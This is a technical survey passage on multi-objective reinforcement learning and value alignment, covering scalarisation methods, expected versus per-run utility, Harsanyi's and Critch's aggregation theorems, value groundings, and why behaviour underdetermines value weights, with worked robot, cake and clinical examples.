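Rescaling each reward separately also ignores correlations. If two rewards tend to rise and fall together, a weighted sum counts what they share twice. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (Olaleye, Moribo and Meribe, 2026) breaks the rewards down into uncorrelated components and shows that the weights on these components are $\Sigma^{1/2}w$ rather than the chosen weights $w$, where $\Sigma$ is the correlation matrix. For two rewards with a correlation of 0.6, chosen weights of 0.8 and 0.2 become 0.65 and 0.35 when rescaled to sum to 1.

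The correction makes the chosen weights apply to the components, but it can give an original reward a negative weight. In this example, the original rewards would get weights of about 0.87 and −0.08. A negative weight favours policies that do worse on that objective, so the guarantee of Pareto optimality is lost. In a test on mathematics problems with two nearly identical rewards, the correction lowered the reward with the smaller weight.

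### Thresholds, distances and soft minimums

Operators who want B need a non-linear rule. The simplest is a threshold, such as the highest punctuality among policies with a safety score of at least 6:

$$\text{maximise } V_{\text{punctuality}}^{\pi} \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_{\text{safety}}^{\pi} \ge 6$$

Among A to E, only B and D are safe enough, and B is more punctual. But a threshold rules out a policy that narrowly misses it, however punctual that policy is. One that scored (9, 5.9) would lose to B despite being more than twice as punctual and almost as safe. Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2022) add in *Using soft maximin for risk averse multi-objective decision-making* that people may not know the right threshold in advance, and that improvements beyond it don't count.

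*Chebyshev scalarisation* measures how far a policy falls short of an ideal. Let $z_i$ be the best score that any policy achieves on objective i. For the robot, the ideal point is (10, 10), which no single policy reaches. The method looks at the largest weighted shortfall,

$$\max_i \; \lambda_i \left(z_i - V_i^{\pi}\right),$$

and picks the policy that makes it smallest. (Qiu and colleagues add a tiny constant to each $z_i$.) With weights of 0.4 on punctuality and 0.6 on safety, B falls short by 0.4 × 6 = 2.4 on punctuality and 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 on safety. C's largest shortfall is 3, D's is 4 and A's is 6, so B wins. The two methods divide up the weights on punctuality as follows:

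| Method | D | B | C | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | below 0.38 | never | 0.38 to 0.71 | above 0.71 |
| Chebyshev | below 0.29 | 0.29 to 0.45 | 0.45 to 0.83 | above 0.83 |

Qiu and colleagues prove that every Pareto-optimal policy minimises this distance for some positive weights, whether or not policies can randomise. The method also gives finer control. For example, if the robot can toss coins, weights of 10/19 and 9/19 select exactly the mixture that averages (6.4, 6).

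With equal weights, (7, 5) ties with C because their largest shortfalls are equal, although C dominates it. The version in Roijers and colleagues' survey breaks the tie by adding a very small multiple of the sum of all the shortfalls. Both versions still depend on the units. If we multiply punctuality by ten, the policy that equal Chebyshev weights pick also changes from C to A.

The *maximin* rule has no weights at all. It picks the policy whose lowest score is highest, which for the robot is C with a lowest score of 5. Since it ignores everything but the lowest score, it cannot tell (5, 5) from (8, 5). Smith and colleagues therefore propose several "soft" versions, which favour the worst-served objective without ignoring the others. The most successful one adds up f(x) over the objectives, where x is the score on an objective and

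$$f(x) = \begin{cases} \ln(x+1) & \text{if } x > 0 \\ 1 - e^{-x} & \text{if } x \le 0 \end{cases}$$

Gains count for less and less as they grow, while losses count for more and more. A gain of 3 counts as about 1.4, but a loss of 3 counts as about 19.

Here the choice of units changes the trade-off. A policy that loses 3 points of safety is better than doing nothing, which scores (0, 0), only if it gains more than 190 million points of punctuality. If we divide both scales by ten, the same loss becomes 0.3, and a gain of about 4.2 points on the old scale is enough.

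Smith and colleagues tested this function in four small simulated worlds. In one of them, an agent can reach its goal in six moves by leaving doors open behind it, which incurs a penalty of 10, or in eight moves by closing them. The function learned faster than a threshold method in three of the four worlds and did equally well by the end. In an earlier workshop paper, *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values*, Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas describe repeating each experiment with one reward scaled by factors from 0.01 to 100. The 2022 paper reports that the function was relatively robust to such changes. This is encouraging for these four tasks, but an operator can't use it to determine which units to choose.

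A single reward usually can't replace any of these rules. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove that if a reward that depends only on the current state and action ranks all policies as a rule does, then some weighted sum of the original rewards gives the same ranking. No weighted sum ranks policies as thresholds or maximin do, except in degenerate cases, such as when every policy passes the threshold. The result applies to ranking *all* policies, and making one policy optimal is easier. If a designer already knows that B is the right policy, a reward for doing whatever B does will make B optimal, but that reward doesn't measure punctuality or safety.

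Under a non-linear rule, the right action can also depend on what has already happened. In an example from Roijers and colleagues, an agent follows the maximin rule and can choose between rewards of (4, 4) and (0, 5). If it has earned (3, 3) so far, it should take (4, 4) and finish with (7, 7). If it has earned (5, 0), it should take (0, 5) and finish with (5, 5), because taking (4, 4) would leave it with (9, 4). An observer who sees only the current state might think the agent's priorities had changed.

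### The average run and every run

Suppose again that the robot can toss coins, and that the operator still requires a safety score of at least 6. On average, the 80–20 mixture of C and D scores (6.4, 6), so it meets the requirement and is more punctual than B. But C's safety score is only 5, so the mixture misses the threshold in 80% of runs, while B never does.

The two verdicts come from applying the utility function u at different points. If **R** is the vector of totals from a single run, the two criteria are

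$$u\big(\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{R}]\big) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathbb{E}\big[u(\mathbf{R})\big].$$

The first criterion, *scalarised expected returns* (SER), is the utility of the expected returns. The second, *expected scalarised returns* (ESR), is the expected utility of the returns. Let u be the punctuality score if safety is at least 6, and 0 otherwise. B scores 4 under both SER and ESR. The mixture scores 6.4 under SER, but it scores 0 under ESR because C's runs are not safe enough and D's are never on time.

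Hayes and colleagues note that the order makes no difference for a linear utility function, since the weighted sum of the averages equals the average of the weighted sums. For non-linear functions it can make a large difference. *AETDICE* (2026) gives an example with three actions in which utility is the sum of the logarithms of the two totals. Returns of (9, 1), (4, 4) and (1, 9) reproduce its figures:

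| Criterion | Best choice | Utility of the average | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | always (9, 1) or always (1, 9) | log 9 | log 9 |
| Utility of expected returns | a fair toss between (9, 1) and (1, 9) | log 25 | log 9 |
| Expected utility of returns | always (4, 4) | log 16 | log 16 |

*An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (2024) recommends the second criterion for choosing a medical treatment because patients, like the towns below the reservoir, depend on a single run. The robot's operator should choose B if the safety requirement is meant to protect pedestrians on each trip, but the mixture complies if a regulator only checks the yearly average. A statement that a policy "keeps safety above 6" is therefore ambiguous, since it could refer to the average or to every run.

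### Harsanyi's argument for weighted sums

The best-known argument for using weighted sums, despite how restrictive they are, comes from the economist John Harsanyi, who asked in 1955 how a group's preferences should depend on those of its members. His theorem assumes that each member ranks lotteries (outcomes with given probabilities) by expected utility, that the group does too, and that the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every member is. It follows that the group's utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities, plus a constant.

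The proof is short. By the third premise, the group's expected utility depends only on the list of its members' expected utilities, so we can write it as F(v), where v is that list. Now toss a coin that gives one lottery, with list v, with probability p, and otherwise another lottery, with list v′. Each member's expected utility is the average of the two, weighted by the probabilities, and so is the group's:

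$$F\big(pv + (1-p)v'\big) = pF(v) + (1-p)F(v')$$

A function that preserves averages in this way is a weighted sum plus a constant. If the group must also prefer whatever all its members prefer, we can take the weights to be zero or positive.

We can try to apply the theorem to a single agent by replacing the members with the agent's values. Skalse and Abate point out that their result is a version of Harsanyi's for reinforcement learning. It needed a separate proof because a process can have infinitely many trajectories and its policies cannot produce every lottery over them.

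Even if we accept the premises, the theorem doesn't determine the weights. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) explains that a theorem of this kind cannot guarantee equal weights unless the scales of the utilities have meaning. As with the robot's units, multiplying one member's utility by ten leaves that member's preferences the same but changes what "equal weights" means.

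The second premise is also controversial. Suppose a parent has one sweet and two children. Giving it to either child may be equally good, but many people think that tossing a coin is fairer and therefore better. A parent who ranks lotteries over who gets the sweet by expected utility cannot agree, because the toss has the same expected utility as giving the sweet to either child. The economist Peter Diamond raised an objection of this kind in 1967. One can reply that the fairness of the procedure is part of the outcome, but then the outcome includes more than who got the sweet.

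Harsanyi's theorem supports adding up utilities for the different values, but getting from there to a weighted sum of *rewards* takes a further argument that these utilities are proportional to the rewards. The theorem doesn't require the utility of safety to be the total safety reward. Someone could hold that the first few points of safety matter far more than the last few. Smith and colleagues' function satisfies all of Harsanyi's premises if we apply it to each run, average the results and treat f(x) as the utility of each objective.

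*On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) shows that if a decision-maker violates the unanimity condition only slightly, their utility is still close to a weighted sum. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) reports that AI alignment researchers use the theorem to justify combining many people's preferences into one utility function, and criticises the practice on practical, political and foundational grounds.

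*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) argues that fixed weights also cause problems when objectives discount the future at different rates. Suppose two objectives start with equal weights, but one has a discount factor of 0.5 and the other 0.9. Viewed from the start, a reward ten steps later counts for about 0.001 of its original value under the first objective and about 0.35 under the second, so the first has less than 0.3% of the total weight. To carry out the original plan, the agent must keep track of how much time has passed, because a reward based only on the current state and action cannot reproduce this shift in weights.

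### Parties with different beliefs

Harsanyi's theorem also assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, studies what happens when they don't. Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares about the colour of the cake, but Alice is 90% sure that it will look red to the robot and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green.

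If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. Suppose they instead tell it to give the whole cake to Alice if the cake looks red and to Bob if it looks green. Based on their own beliefs, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both therefore prefer this policy, which amounts to a bet on the colour.

A robot that waits to see the cake and then maximises a weighted sum with fixed weights cannot follow this policy. If Alice's weight is between 1/3 and 2/3, the robot splits the cake whatever its colour. Above 2/3 Alice always gets the whole cake, and below 1/3 Bob does. At exactly 1/3 or 2/3 two options tie, but Critch shows that no way of breaking the ties gives both parties 27.

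Critch's theorem describes what a Pareto-optimal policy does instead. The parties start with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$. At each step, the policy chooses the action that maximises

$$w_1 P_1 \cdot \mathbb{E}_1[U_1] + w_2 P_2 \cdot \mathbb{E}_2[U_2],$$

where $P_j$ is the probability that party j's beliefs gave to everything the robot has observed so far, given its actions. $\mathbb{E}_j[U_j]$ is the utility that party j would now expect, by their own beliefs. The policy thus uses each party's own beliefs to judge what is good for them, and over time it gives more priority to whoever predicted the observations better.

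The proof uses the result about polytopes. If the parties can mix policies by tossing coins, each Pareto-optimal policy maximises $w_1\mathbb{E}_1[U_1] + w_2\mathbb{E}_2[U_2]$ for some fixed weights, with both expectations taken before anything happens. Each party's expectation is an average over everything the robot might observe, with each possible observation counted in proportion to the probability that party gave it. When the robot decides what to do after a particular observation, those probabilities multiply the weights. In the cake example with equal starting weights, a red cake makes the weights 0.9 to 0.1. Giving it all to Alice then scores 27, splitting it scores 20 and giving it all to Bob scores 3.

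Suppose a new cake arrives every day. Alice and Bob each keep their own beliefs about the colour, which are the same for every cake and treat the days as independent. After two red cakes, the ratio of the weights is 81 to 1. After one red and one green, it is back to 1 to 1, and the robot splits the second cake. If Alice and Bob agreed in their beliefs, every observation would multiply both weights by the same number, so the ratio would never change and the robot would maximise Harsanyi's weighted sum.

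*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) presents the theorem as a generalisation of Harsanyi's. Both papers allow one of the starting weights to be zero, and maximising the sum then guarantees only weak optimality. The policy needs to remember what it has observed, and it can be hard to find because each party's beliefs amount to a different model of how the world responds to actions. Grand-Clément notes that when two models may have different transition probabilities, finding the policy with the best equally weighted sum of returns is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case efficiently.

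The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob know each other's beliefs and still disagree. In practice, Bob's confidence might give Alice a reason to reconsider her own beliefs. Alice and Bob may also have an incentive to misreport their beliefs or utilities. The theorem also does not specify the starting weights, so a policy that serves only Alice can still be Pareto-optimal. Critch lists these as problems for future work.

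It is also unclear how much their agreement should count in the policy's favour. Whatever the cake's colour, the bet gives one owner 30 and the other nothing, whereas splitting the cake gives them a total of 40. No single probability of a red cake would make both of them expect more than 20 from the bet, so at least one of them is accepting it because of a mistaken belief. A mediator might reasonably refuse to build such a robot, even though both owners want it.

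If they do build it, its behaviour will be easy to misread. Someone who sees it give Alice one red cake after another could conclude that its owners had agreed to favour Alice, when they had actually started with equal weights.

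## From a named value to a reward function

Weights, thresholds and the other rules for choosing a policy work on numbers, which we have mostly taken as given so far. But before an operator can weigh safety against punctuality, someone has to decide how safe each trajectory is, and the word "safety" alone doesn't determine that.

### Rankings, numbers and rewards

*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* breaks the task into steps. An example from Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues illustrates them. A driver who cares about efficiency and sustainability can take either a short trip through a congested city centre or a motorway trip that takes slightly longer but uses much less fuel.

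Each value starts as a *label* and gets its meaning from a ranking of trajectories by how well they align with it. The ranking must be a *weak order*, meaning it compares every pair of trajectories, allows ties and is transitive (if A ranks above B and B above C, then A ranks above C). For example, the city route ranks higher on efficiency and the motorway higher on sustainability. A *grounding* is a set of such rankings, one for each value.

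An *alignment function* $A_v$ then gives every trajectory τ a number that reproduces the ranking for value v, so that a higher number means better alignment. For the driver, the numbers are time and fuel costs with a minus sign:

| Route | Efficiency | Sustainability |
|---|---|---|
| City centre | −1.8 | −2.0 |
| Motorway | −2.1 | −1.2 |

The last step is to divide each number among the steps of the trajectory. We need a reward function $R_v$ such that

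$$A_v(\tau) = \sum_i R_v(s_i, a_i),$$

where $s_i$ and $a_i$ are the state and action at step i. This is easy for the driver, because each stretch of road has its own time and fuel cost. A reward vector that does this for every value *implements* the grounding, and adding it to a model of the roads gives a MOMDP.

Some rankings can't be turned into a reward function without changing the state. *A Computational Framework for Human Values* (Osman and d'Inverno, 2024) discusses uHelp, an app through which people find help with everyday tasks. One group of users took fairness to mean that volunteers share the work equally. Suppose there are two tasks and two volunteers, Ana and Ben. Giving the second task to whoever didn't do the first must earn a higher reward than giving it to the same person again. A reward function can meet this condition only if the state records who did the first task.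 Adding a tally of past work to the state solves the problem but increases the number of states.

### Value systems

A *value system* is also a weak order over trajectories, but it ranks them by everything the agent values, based on a grounding. Both papers assume that a weighted sum of the alignment functions can represent this order.

If the driver gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability, the city route scores 2 × (−1.8) − 2.0 = −5.6 and the motorway scores −5.4, so the driver takes the motorway. The city route is better on efficiency, which has the larger weight, but a weighted sum lets a large gain in sustainability make up for a small loss of efficiency. A driver who put efficiency strictly first, and used sustainability only to break ties, would take the city route.

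The linear form also leaves out people who oppose a value. In Schwartz's surveys, respondents rate how important each value is as a guiding principle in their lives, on a scale from −1 to 7, where −1 means they oppose it. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues allow a weight of zero, for someone indifferent to a value, but no negative weights.

A grounding that consists only of rankings does not determine a linear value system. If we change the motorway's efficiency from −2.1 to −3, the city route is still more efficient, so the grounding stays the same. But the motorway now scores −7.2, and the same driver with the same weights takes the city route. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues therefore use a stricter definition, under which two groundings are equivalent only if they rank trajectories identically under every linear value system. They prove that two groundings are equivalent if we can turn one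 into the other by multiplying all the scores by the same positive number and then adding a constant for each value. Multiplying the scores for just one value would change what the weights mean.

### Total or average?

Researchers disagree on how to calculate a trajectory's overall alignment from its steps. Many score norms by how well they promote a value, but according to *Encoding Ethics to Compute Value-Aligned Norms*, they typically neglect the mathematics of these scores. The paper names an early version of *Value alignment* (Sierra, Osman and colleagues, 2021) as an exception. Sierra and colleagues describe a value by how much an agent prefers one state of the world to another, on a scale from −1 to 1. A norm's alignment with the value is the average of these preferences over all transitions possible under the norm. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues add up the steps instead of averaging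 them.

The two methods can disagree when trajectories differ in length:

| Trajectory | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Ten steps at 0.5 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Two steps at 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.9 |

Averaging the proximity scores ranks the firefighter who rushes in unprepared above the careful one. The unprepared run ends after two rescues, each worth 1 on proximity, so its average is a perfect 1. The careful run gets everyone out in eight steps but averages 0.475. Adding up the scores ranks the runs correctly, with 3.8 for the careful run and 2 for the unprepared one.

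The average is also a poor measure for quantities such as fuel use, where the total matters. A detour over ten stretches of road that each burn 0.1 units of fuel burns less per stretch than a direct route over two stretches that burn 0.4 each, but it burns more fuel overall. For other values, the total is the wrong measure. An assistant that answers 90 of 100 questions truthfully gives 80 more true answers than one that answers ten out of ten truthfully, but it is not more truthful. The choice between total and average is part of what the value means, and a designer may need to make it separately for each value.

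Researchers often avoid the problem by fixing the path length. Sierra and colleagues suggest sampling paths of equal length, and Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues compare firefighting policies over 50 actions. When lengths are equal, the total is the average times a constant.

Even the average can be computed in more than one way. Sierra and colleagues pool all the transitions, so if the two trajectories in the table are the only possible ones, the result is 6.8/12, or about 0.57. Barez and Torr (2023), in *Measuring Value Alignment*, average within each trajectory and then across trajectories, which gives 0.7. Both methods treat all trajectories as equally likely, though both papers say one could use probabilities instead.

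Barez and Torr's example of a self-driving car compares a norm of always driving slowly with a norm of driving fast when it is safe. The slow car stays in the state "safe", so nothing changes and its alignment with safety is 0. The fast car can end up in an accident and scores about −0.22. The ranking is sensible, but a car that stayed in the state "unsafe" for the whole trip would also score 0, because this method measures changes for the better or worse. By contrast, a reward function can give credit for every step that the car spends in safety.

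### Protocols as policies

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues use a discounted measure, which lets them connect this work to reinforcement learning. In their setting, an organisation writes a protocol for its members that gives each action in each state a recommendation strength from 0 (forbidden) to 1 (obligatory). If we treat this strength as the probability that a member takes the action, the protocol is a policy.

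They define the alignment of a path with a value as

$$(1-\gamma)\sum_{i=0}^{\infty} \gamma^i \, \text{align}(s_i, a_i, s_{i+1}),$$

where "align" scores a single transition between −1 and 1. The alignment of a protocol is the expected alignment of the paths it produces. Because the factors $(1-\gamma)\gamma^i$ add up to 1, this is an average that gives early steps more weight. But when a run ends, the missing later steps count as 0, so length matters again. At γ = 0.9, the ten steps at 0.5 score 0.33 and the two steps at 0.9 score 0.17, which is the same order as their totals. At γ = 0.5 they score 0.50 and 0.68, the same order as their averages.

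The paper's theorem is that a protocol is Pareto-optimal in its alignment with the values if and only if it is a Pareto-optimal policy of the MOMDP whose rewards are the "align" scores. To prove it, we take the factor (1 − γ) out of the expectation. What remains is the policy's expected discounted return, so for each value

$$\text{alignment of } \pi = (1-\gamma)\, V^{\pi}.$$

The factor is positive and the same for every protocol and value, so multiplying by it never changes which of two scores is higher, and so never changes which protocols dominate others.

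The proof assumes that the world has the Markov property and that γ is less than 1. Barez and Torr note that real environments often lack the Markov property. Because γ must be less than 1, the theorem doesn't cover the plain average, which can rank protocols differently. The theorem also doesn't show that the "align" scores are accurate. If they misrepresent a value, a Pareto-optimal protocol can still serve that value badly.

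The resulting numbers also depend on when each value is served. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues work through a protocol under which the firefighter assesses the situation, contains the fire in three steps and then evacuates four people. At γ = 0.7, the protocol's alignment is 0.83 with professionalism and 0.12 with proximity, whereas the plain averages of the same eight steps are 0.88 and 0.51. Proximity falls so far because the rescues come last, and at this discount factor even the first counts for only 24% of what it would at the start. A fire chief who saw only the 0.12 might conclude that the protocol hardly serves proximity, although everyone gets out alive.

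### Where groundings come from

A model's designers choose most groundings. In the Shanghai road network that Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues use as a test case, the reward for sustainability is negative fuel consumption and the reward for efficiency is negative travel time. Both quantities are measurable, and one can argue about whether they are the right ones.

The firefighter scores are harder to check because they come from the designers' judgement, and the proximity scores discussed here could not have been predicted from the definitions alone. Osman and colleagues treat proximity mainly as fast intervention when lives are at stake. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues define it as knowing and understanding the society and the territory and how the incident affects them. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues define it as saving as many lives as possible, at all costs. Yet the first two papers use the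 same scores for the corresponding actions. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues give "Assess and plan" −0.5 on proximity because it delays the rescue, although one might expect an action that improves understanding to score well under their definition. The action that makes the equipment ready scores −0.1 in both papers, but one describes it as preparing the equipment and the other as coordinating with other agencies.

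A second source is the people who work with the values. In *User Study Design for Identifying the Semantics of Bioethical Principles*, Rodriguez-Soto, Osman and colleagues try to give concrete meaning to the four principles that dominate medical ethics: beneficence (doing the patient good), non-maleficence (avoiding harm), autonomy and justice. They began with several months of discussions with three doctors at the Hospital del Mar in Barcelona. For beneficence and non-maleficence, the discussions produced a list of patient characteristics, such as pain, frailty and expected survival, and a general formula that adds up how these change after treatment, though its exact functions proved slow to work out. For autonomy, the doctors named three norms: inform patients unless they prefer not to know, respect their wishes about treatment, and don't coerce or persuade them. For justice, they found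 no norms, partly because it depends on how similar patients have fared, which can't be seen from a single case.

The paper therefore proposes a questionnaire for ten doctors and nurses, with 150 invented but realistic cases. In the first phase, each participant predicts how 15 patients will respond to a treatment. In the second, each participant judges whether the treatment in 45 other cases promotes, demotes or doesn't affect each principle, so every case gets three judgements. A search algorithm then looks for the arithmetic formula that best fits the answers, with a penalty for complexity. Asking about cases is a good idea because most people find judging a case easier than writing an equation.

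Machines can also learn groundings, as in both papers by Holgado-Sánchez and co-authors, which use comparisons of trajectories. In *Towards Automating the Design of Value-Aligned Clinical Protocols*, Rodriguez-Soto, Osman and colleagues (2025) propose estimating the scores by regression on cases that clinicians have labelled. For each patient state, their algorithm then picks an action that no other action dominates. A policy made up of such actions can still be dominated as a whole, as in the example of the delivery robot with two stops.

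### Disputed, overlapping and shifting meanings

When people disagree about what a value means, a single grounding misrepresents some of them. The uHelp users who supported older people wanted volunteers to share the work. An earlier group of single mothers took fairness to mean a balance of give and take, so that nobody asks for more help than they offer. By that standard, an older person who only receives help is being unfair.

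Even the single mothers' definition has two versions. Suppose a user has offered help ten times, been chosen to help twice and asked for help five times. She has done her share if offers count, but not if only the help she gave counts. Osman and d'Inverno propose to represent a value as a branching diagram, with the general concept at the top, narrower interpretations below it and properties that a computer can check at the bottom. The diagram shows users where they disagree but doesn't resolve the disagreement.

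A disagreement about what a value means can also look like a disagreement about how much it matters. Suppose a volunteer who helps older people cares about fairness above all, but the model grounds fairness as give and take. The volunteer will keep choosing outcomes that the model scores as unfair, and an algorithm that infers weights from those choices will give fairness a low weight. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies* accepts that one can compare people's value systems only on a shared grounding, and leaves separate groundings for each person to future work.

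Values can also overlap in meaning. Osman and d'Inverno give the example of equal treatment, which belongs to both social justice and equality. If a housing office weights social justice, equality and speed equally, and grounds the first two in equal treatment alone, equal treatment gets two thirds of the weight even though nobody decided it should.

Other values are distinct but go together in practice. On the Shanghai roads, faster stretches also tend to use less fuel. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues simulated a driver who put no weight on sustainability and two thirds on efficiency, and their algorithm inferred weights of about 15% and 45%. The inferred weights led to almost the same routes, so they predict this driver well on these roads but misdescribe the driver's values. Correcting this would require data from roads where faster routes use more fuel, since redefining the values would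 not help.

Dependence on context is less of a problem if the state includes the relevant context. Professionalism scores for evacuation already fall as the fire gets worse, and a model of uHelp could record which community a user belongs to and apply that community's idea of fairness. But it is hard to know in advance which context is relevant. In the bioethics study, the researchers and doctors expect that the diagnosis doesn't affect whether a treatment promotes a principle once the patient's general characteristics are known. But the participants don't see the diagnosis when they judge the principles, so their answers can hardly show whether it would have changed their minds.

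### Duties

The bioethics paper follows the ethicist Robert Veatch in separating values that concern consequences, such as beneficence, from values that concern duties, such as autonomy. Misinforming a patient violates autonomy even if good comes of it. A sum of rewards does not easily capture this, because rewards for other acts can offset the penalty for a violation. If a doctor earns +1 for each truthful conversation and −1 for each lie, ten truthful conversations and one lie score 9, which is more than the 5 scored by five truthful conversations and no lies.

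We can repair this ranking by giving 0 for the truth and −1 for a lie, so that the best trajectories are those without lies. But the agent will then tell one lie to avoid telling two later, which someone who thinks that the duty forbids every lie would reject. If the rewards are combined in a weighted sum, the agent will also lie when doing so gains enough beneficence. A very large penalty can prevent this. If a run has 50 steps and the weighted sum of the other rewards always lies between −1 and 1, no lie can gain more than 100 points, so a penalty above 100 is enough. But a 1% risk of misinforming someone by accident then lowers the expected return by more than one point, and the agent may avoid talking to patients at all.

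These problems come from adding things up. Osman and d'Inverno point out that a checkable property can concern an act itself, as in "lying is never acceptable", so a machine can represent the duty. Sierra and colleagues acknowledge that their consequentialist view ultimately commits them to values that can be measured against each other. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues hypothesize that the model can reproduce the results of people's deliberation accurately enough, without claiming that people reason this way, and they plan to test this on real cases. Until someone does, it seems safer to treat strict duties, such as the delivery robot's duty not to trespass, as limits on the allowed policies.

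### Is there a consensus in medicine?

*Learning the Value Systems of Societies* responds to the problem of disputed meanings by arguing that people in many societies and fields of work nearly agree on what the values mean and differ mainly in how much weight they give them. Its real-world example is medicine, for which it cites the bioethics user study.

That study offers little support. It describes how to collect judgements but reports no figures on whether clinicians agree. Its preliminary results reflect the views of three doctors at one hospital, who could not say what justice requires. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues also hope to compare how hospitals, countries and cultures understand the principles, so they evidently regard agreement as an open question. The 2025 proposal for clinical protocols also presents a method but no data on agreement.

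Many clinicians accept the four principles, but they may ground them differently. The questionnaire could provide better evidence of agreement, because three people judge every case and one could count how often all three give the same answer. The designers chose cases in which the principles are likely to conflict, so a high rate of agreement would be impressive. Even then, the answers "promoted", "demoted" and "not affected" would not show that clinicians agree on *how much* better one treatment is than another, and a linear value system depends on those amounts. Near-consensus on beneficence and non-maleficence is a reasonable guess, but nobody in this line of work has tested it yet. Justice does not yet have a definition that clinicians could agree on.

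## Why behaviour rarely reveals one value system

Even when people agree on what each value means, an agent's behaviour usually doesn't reveal how much weight it gives each one, because many value systems fit that behaviour equally well. If the agent makes mistakes, as people do, its behaviour rules out almost no value systems without further assumptions.

### What it takes to explain a policy by its values

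*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* criticises some earlier methods for lacking *value-based interpretability*. We can pin the term down by asking what has to be true when someone claims that "this policy follows value system W", for example that a delivery robot gives punctuality and safety equal weight. There are four conditions:

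1. The values have names that people recognise, such as "safety" rather than "objective 2".
2. The grounding of each value matches what people mean by it.
3. The weights in W reproduce the policy's choices.
4. The same weights predict its choices in situations that nobody used to find them.

These conditions can fail separately. If the safety reward only counts how often the robot brakes, a robot that brakes unnecessarily will score well, and the explanation fails the second condition. Policy B fails the third because no weights make it the best choice. The fourth rules out explanations fitted after the fact, because someone who can pick new weights after every trip can explain most of what a robot does.

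Much of the research on explaining trained agents does not address which values their behaviour serves. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers and sorts them by whether they explain a whole policy, a sequence of steps or a single action. One common approach trains a decision tree to imitate a neural network's policy. The tree might contain the rule "if a pedestrian is within five metres, brake", which people can read and check. Other tools, such as LIME and SHAP, estimate how much each input contributed to a decision. They might show that the distance to the nearest pedestrian mattered most. But both findings would be the same whether the robot brakes to protect people or to avoid damage to itself. An engineer who finds the units in the network that detect pedestrians still would not know why the robot brakes for them.

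A vector reward is not enough either. An engineer who trains a network on separate rewards for punctuality and safety has met the first condition, but still has to check the other three. Learning by imitation may not meet even the first condition. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues point out that when a machine learns by copying people, we often cannot explain its behaviour in terms of the ethical principles behind it.

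### Many weights, one policy

Suppose the first two conditions hold, and we also know that the robot's operator uses a weighted sum. An observer who sees the robot follow C then learns that the weight on punctuality is between 5/13 and 5/7 (roughly 38% to 71%). Because this range includes 50%, the observer cannot tell which of the two values has more weight. Watching more deliveries in the same town would not narrow the range, because every weight in it leads to the same deliveries.

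Researchers call points such as 5/13 and 5/7, where the best policy changes, *corner weights*. *Demonstration Guided Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) assigns corner weights to the demonstrations its agent learns from, because training at these points offers the largest potential improvement. This is a sensible way to speed up learning, but the demonstrator may have had different weights in mind.

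The width of the range matters when the robot faces a new choice. Suppose it moves to a district where only two policies are possible, with return vectors (9, 2) and (6, 6). With a weight of 0.4 on punctuality, the second policy scores higher, at 6 against 4.8. With a weight of 0.7, the first scores higher, at 6.9 against 6. If the true weight is 0.7 and the company has explained C with a weight of 0.4, its explanation meets the third condition but fails the fourth.

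Choosing C does not show that the operator uses weights. The maximin rule, which has no weights, also selects C in the town and would select (6, 6) in the new district. An operator with a weight of 0.6 would also choose C in the town but would choose (9, 2) in the new district.

### Many rewards, one behaviour

So far the observer has known how punctual and how safe each policy is. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, the observer does not start with this knowledge and tries to infer the reward function itself from behaviour. The main difficulty is that many reward functions make the observed policy optimal, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell called "degeneracy" in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). These functions always include a reward of zero everywhere, under which all policies are equally good. Ng and Russell suggested picking the reward under which the observed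 policy stands out most from worse ones. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes later algorithms as using different principles to choose from the same set of rewards. The behaviour itself gives no reason to prefer one of these rewards to another.

Some of this ambiguity looks harmless, since multiplying all rewards by ten never changes which policy is best. Adding a constant to the reward at every step doesn't change it either if all runs have the same length, but *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026) cautions that it can when their length varies. For example, a robot given a large enough bonus per step would gain by taking detours.

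A less obvious change is *potential shaping*, which Ng and co-workers studied in 1999. We give each state s any number Φ(s), its potential, and replace the reward R for a step from s to s′ by

$$R'(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Arriving in a state adds its potential to the return and leaving subtracts it, so the two cancel. If final states have a potential of zero, only the starting state's potential remains, and it changes every policy's return by the same amount. The policies therefore keep their order.

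Suppose the robot can reach a customer through the market square or along a back street, and that the turn towards the square leads past a school. The table gives the safety reward for each action, before and after we shape it with a potential of 4 for the square and 0 elsewhere (and γ = 1):

| Action | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Turn left, past the school, to the square | −2 | +2 |
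| Cross the square to the customer | −1 | −5 |
| Turn right into the back street | −1 | −1 |
| Follow the back street to the customer | 0 | 0 |

The route through the square totals −3 and the back street −1 in both columns, so a robot that maximises either total turns right. But anyone who read the second column as an account of what safety means would wrongly conclude that driving past a school improves safety.

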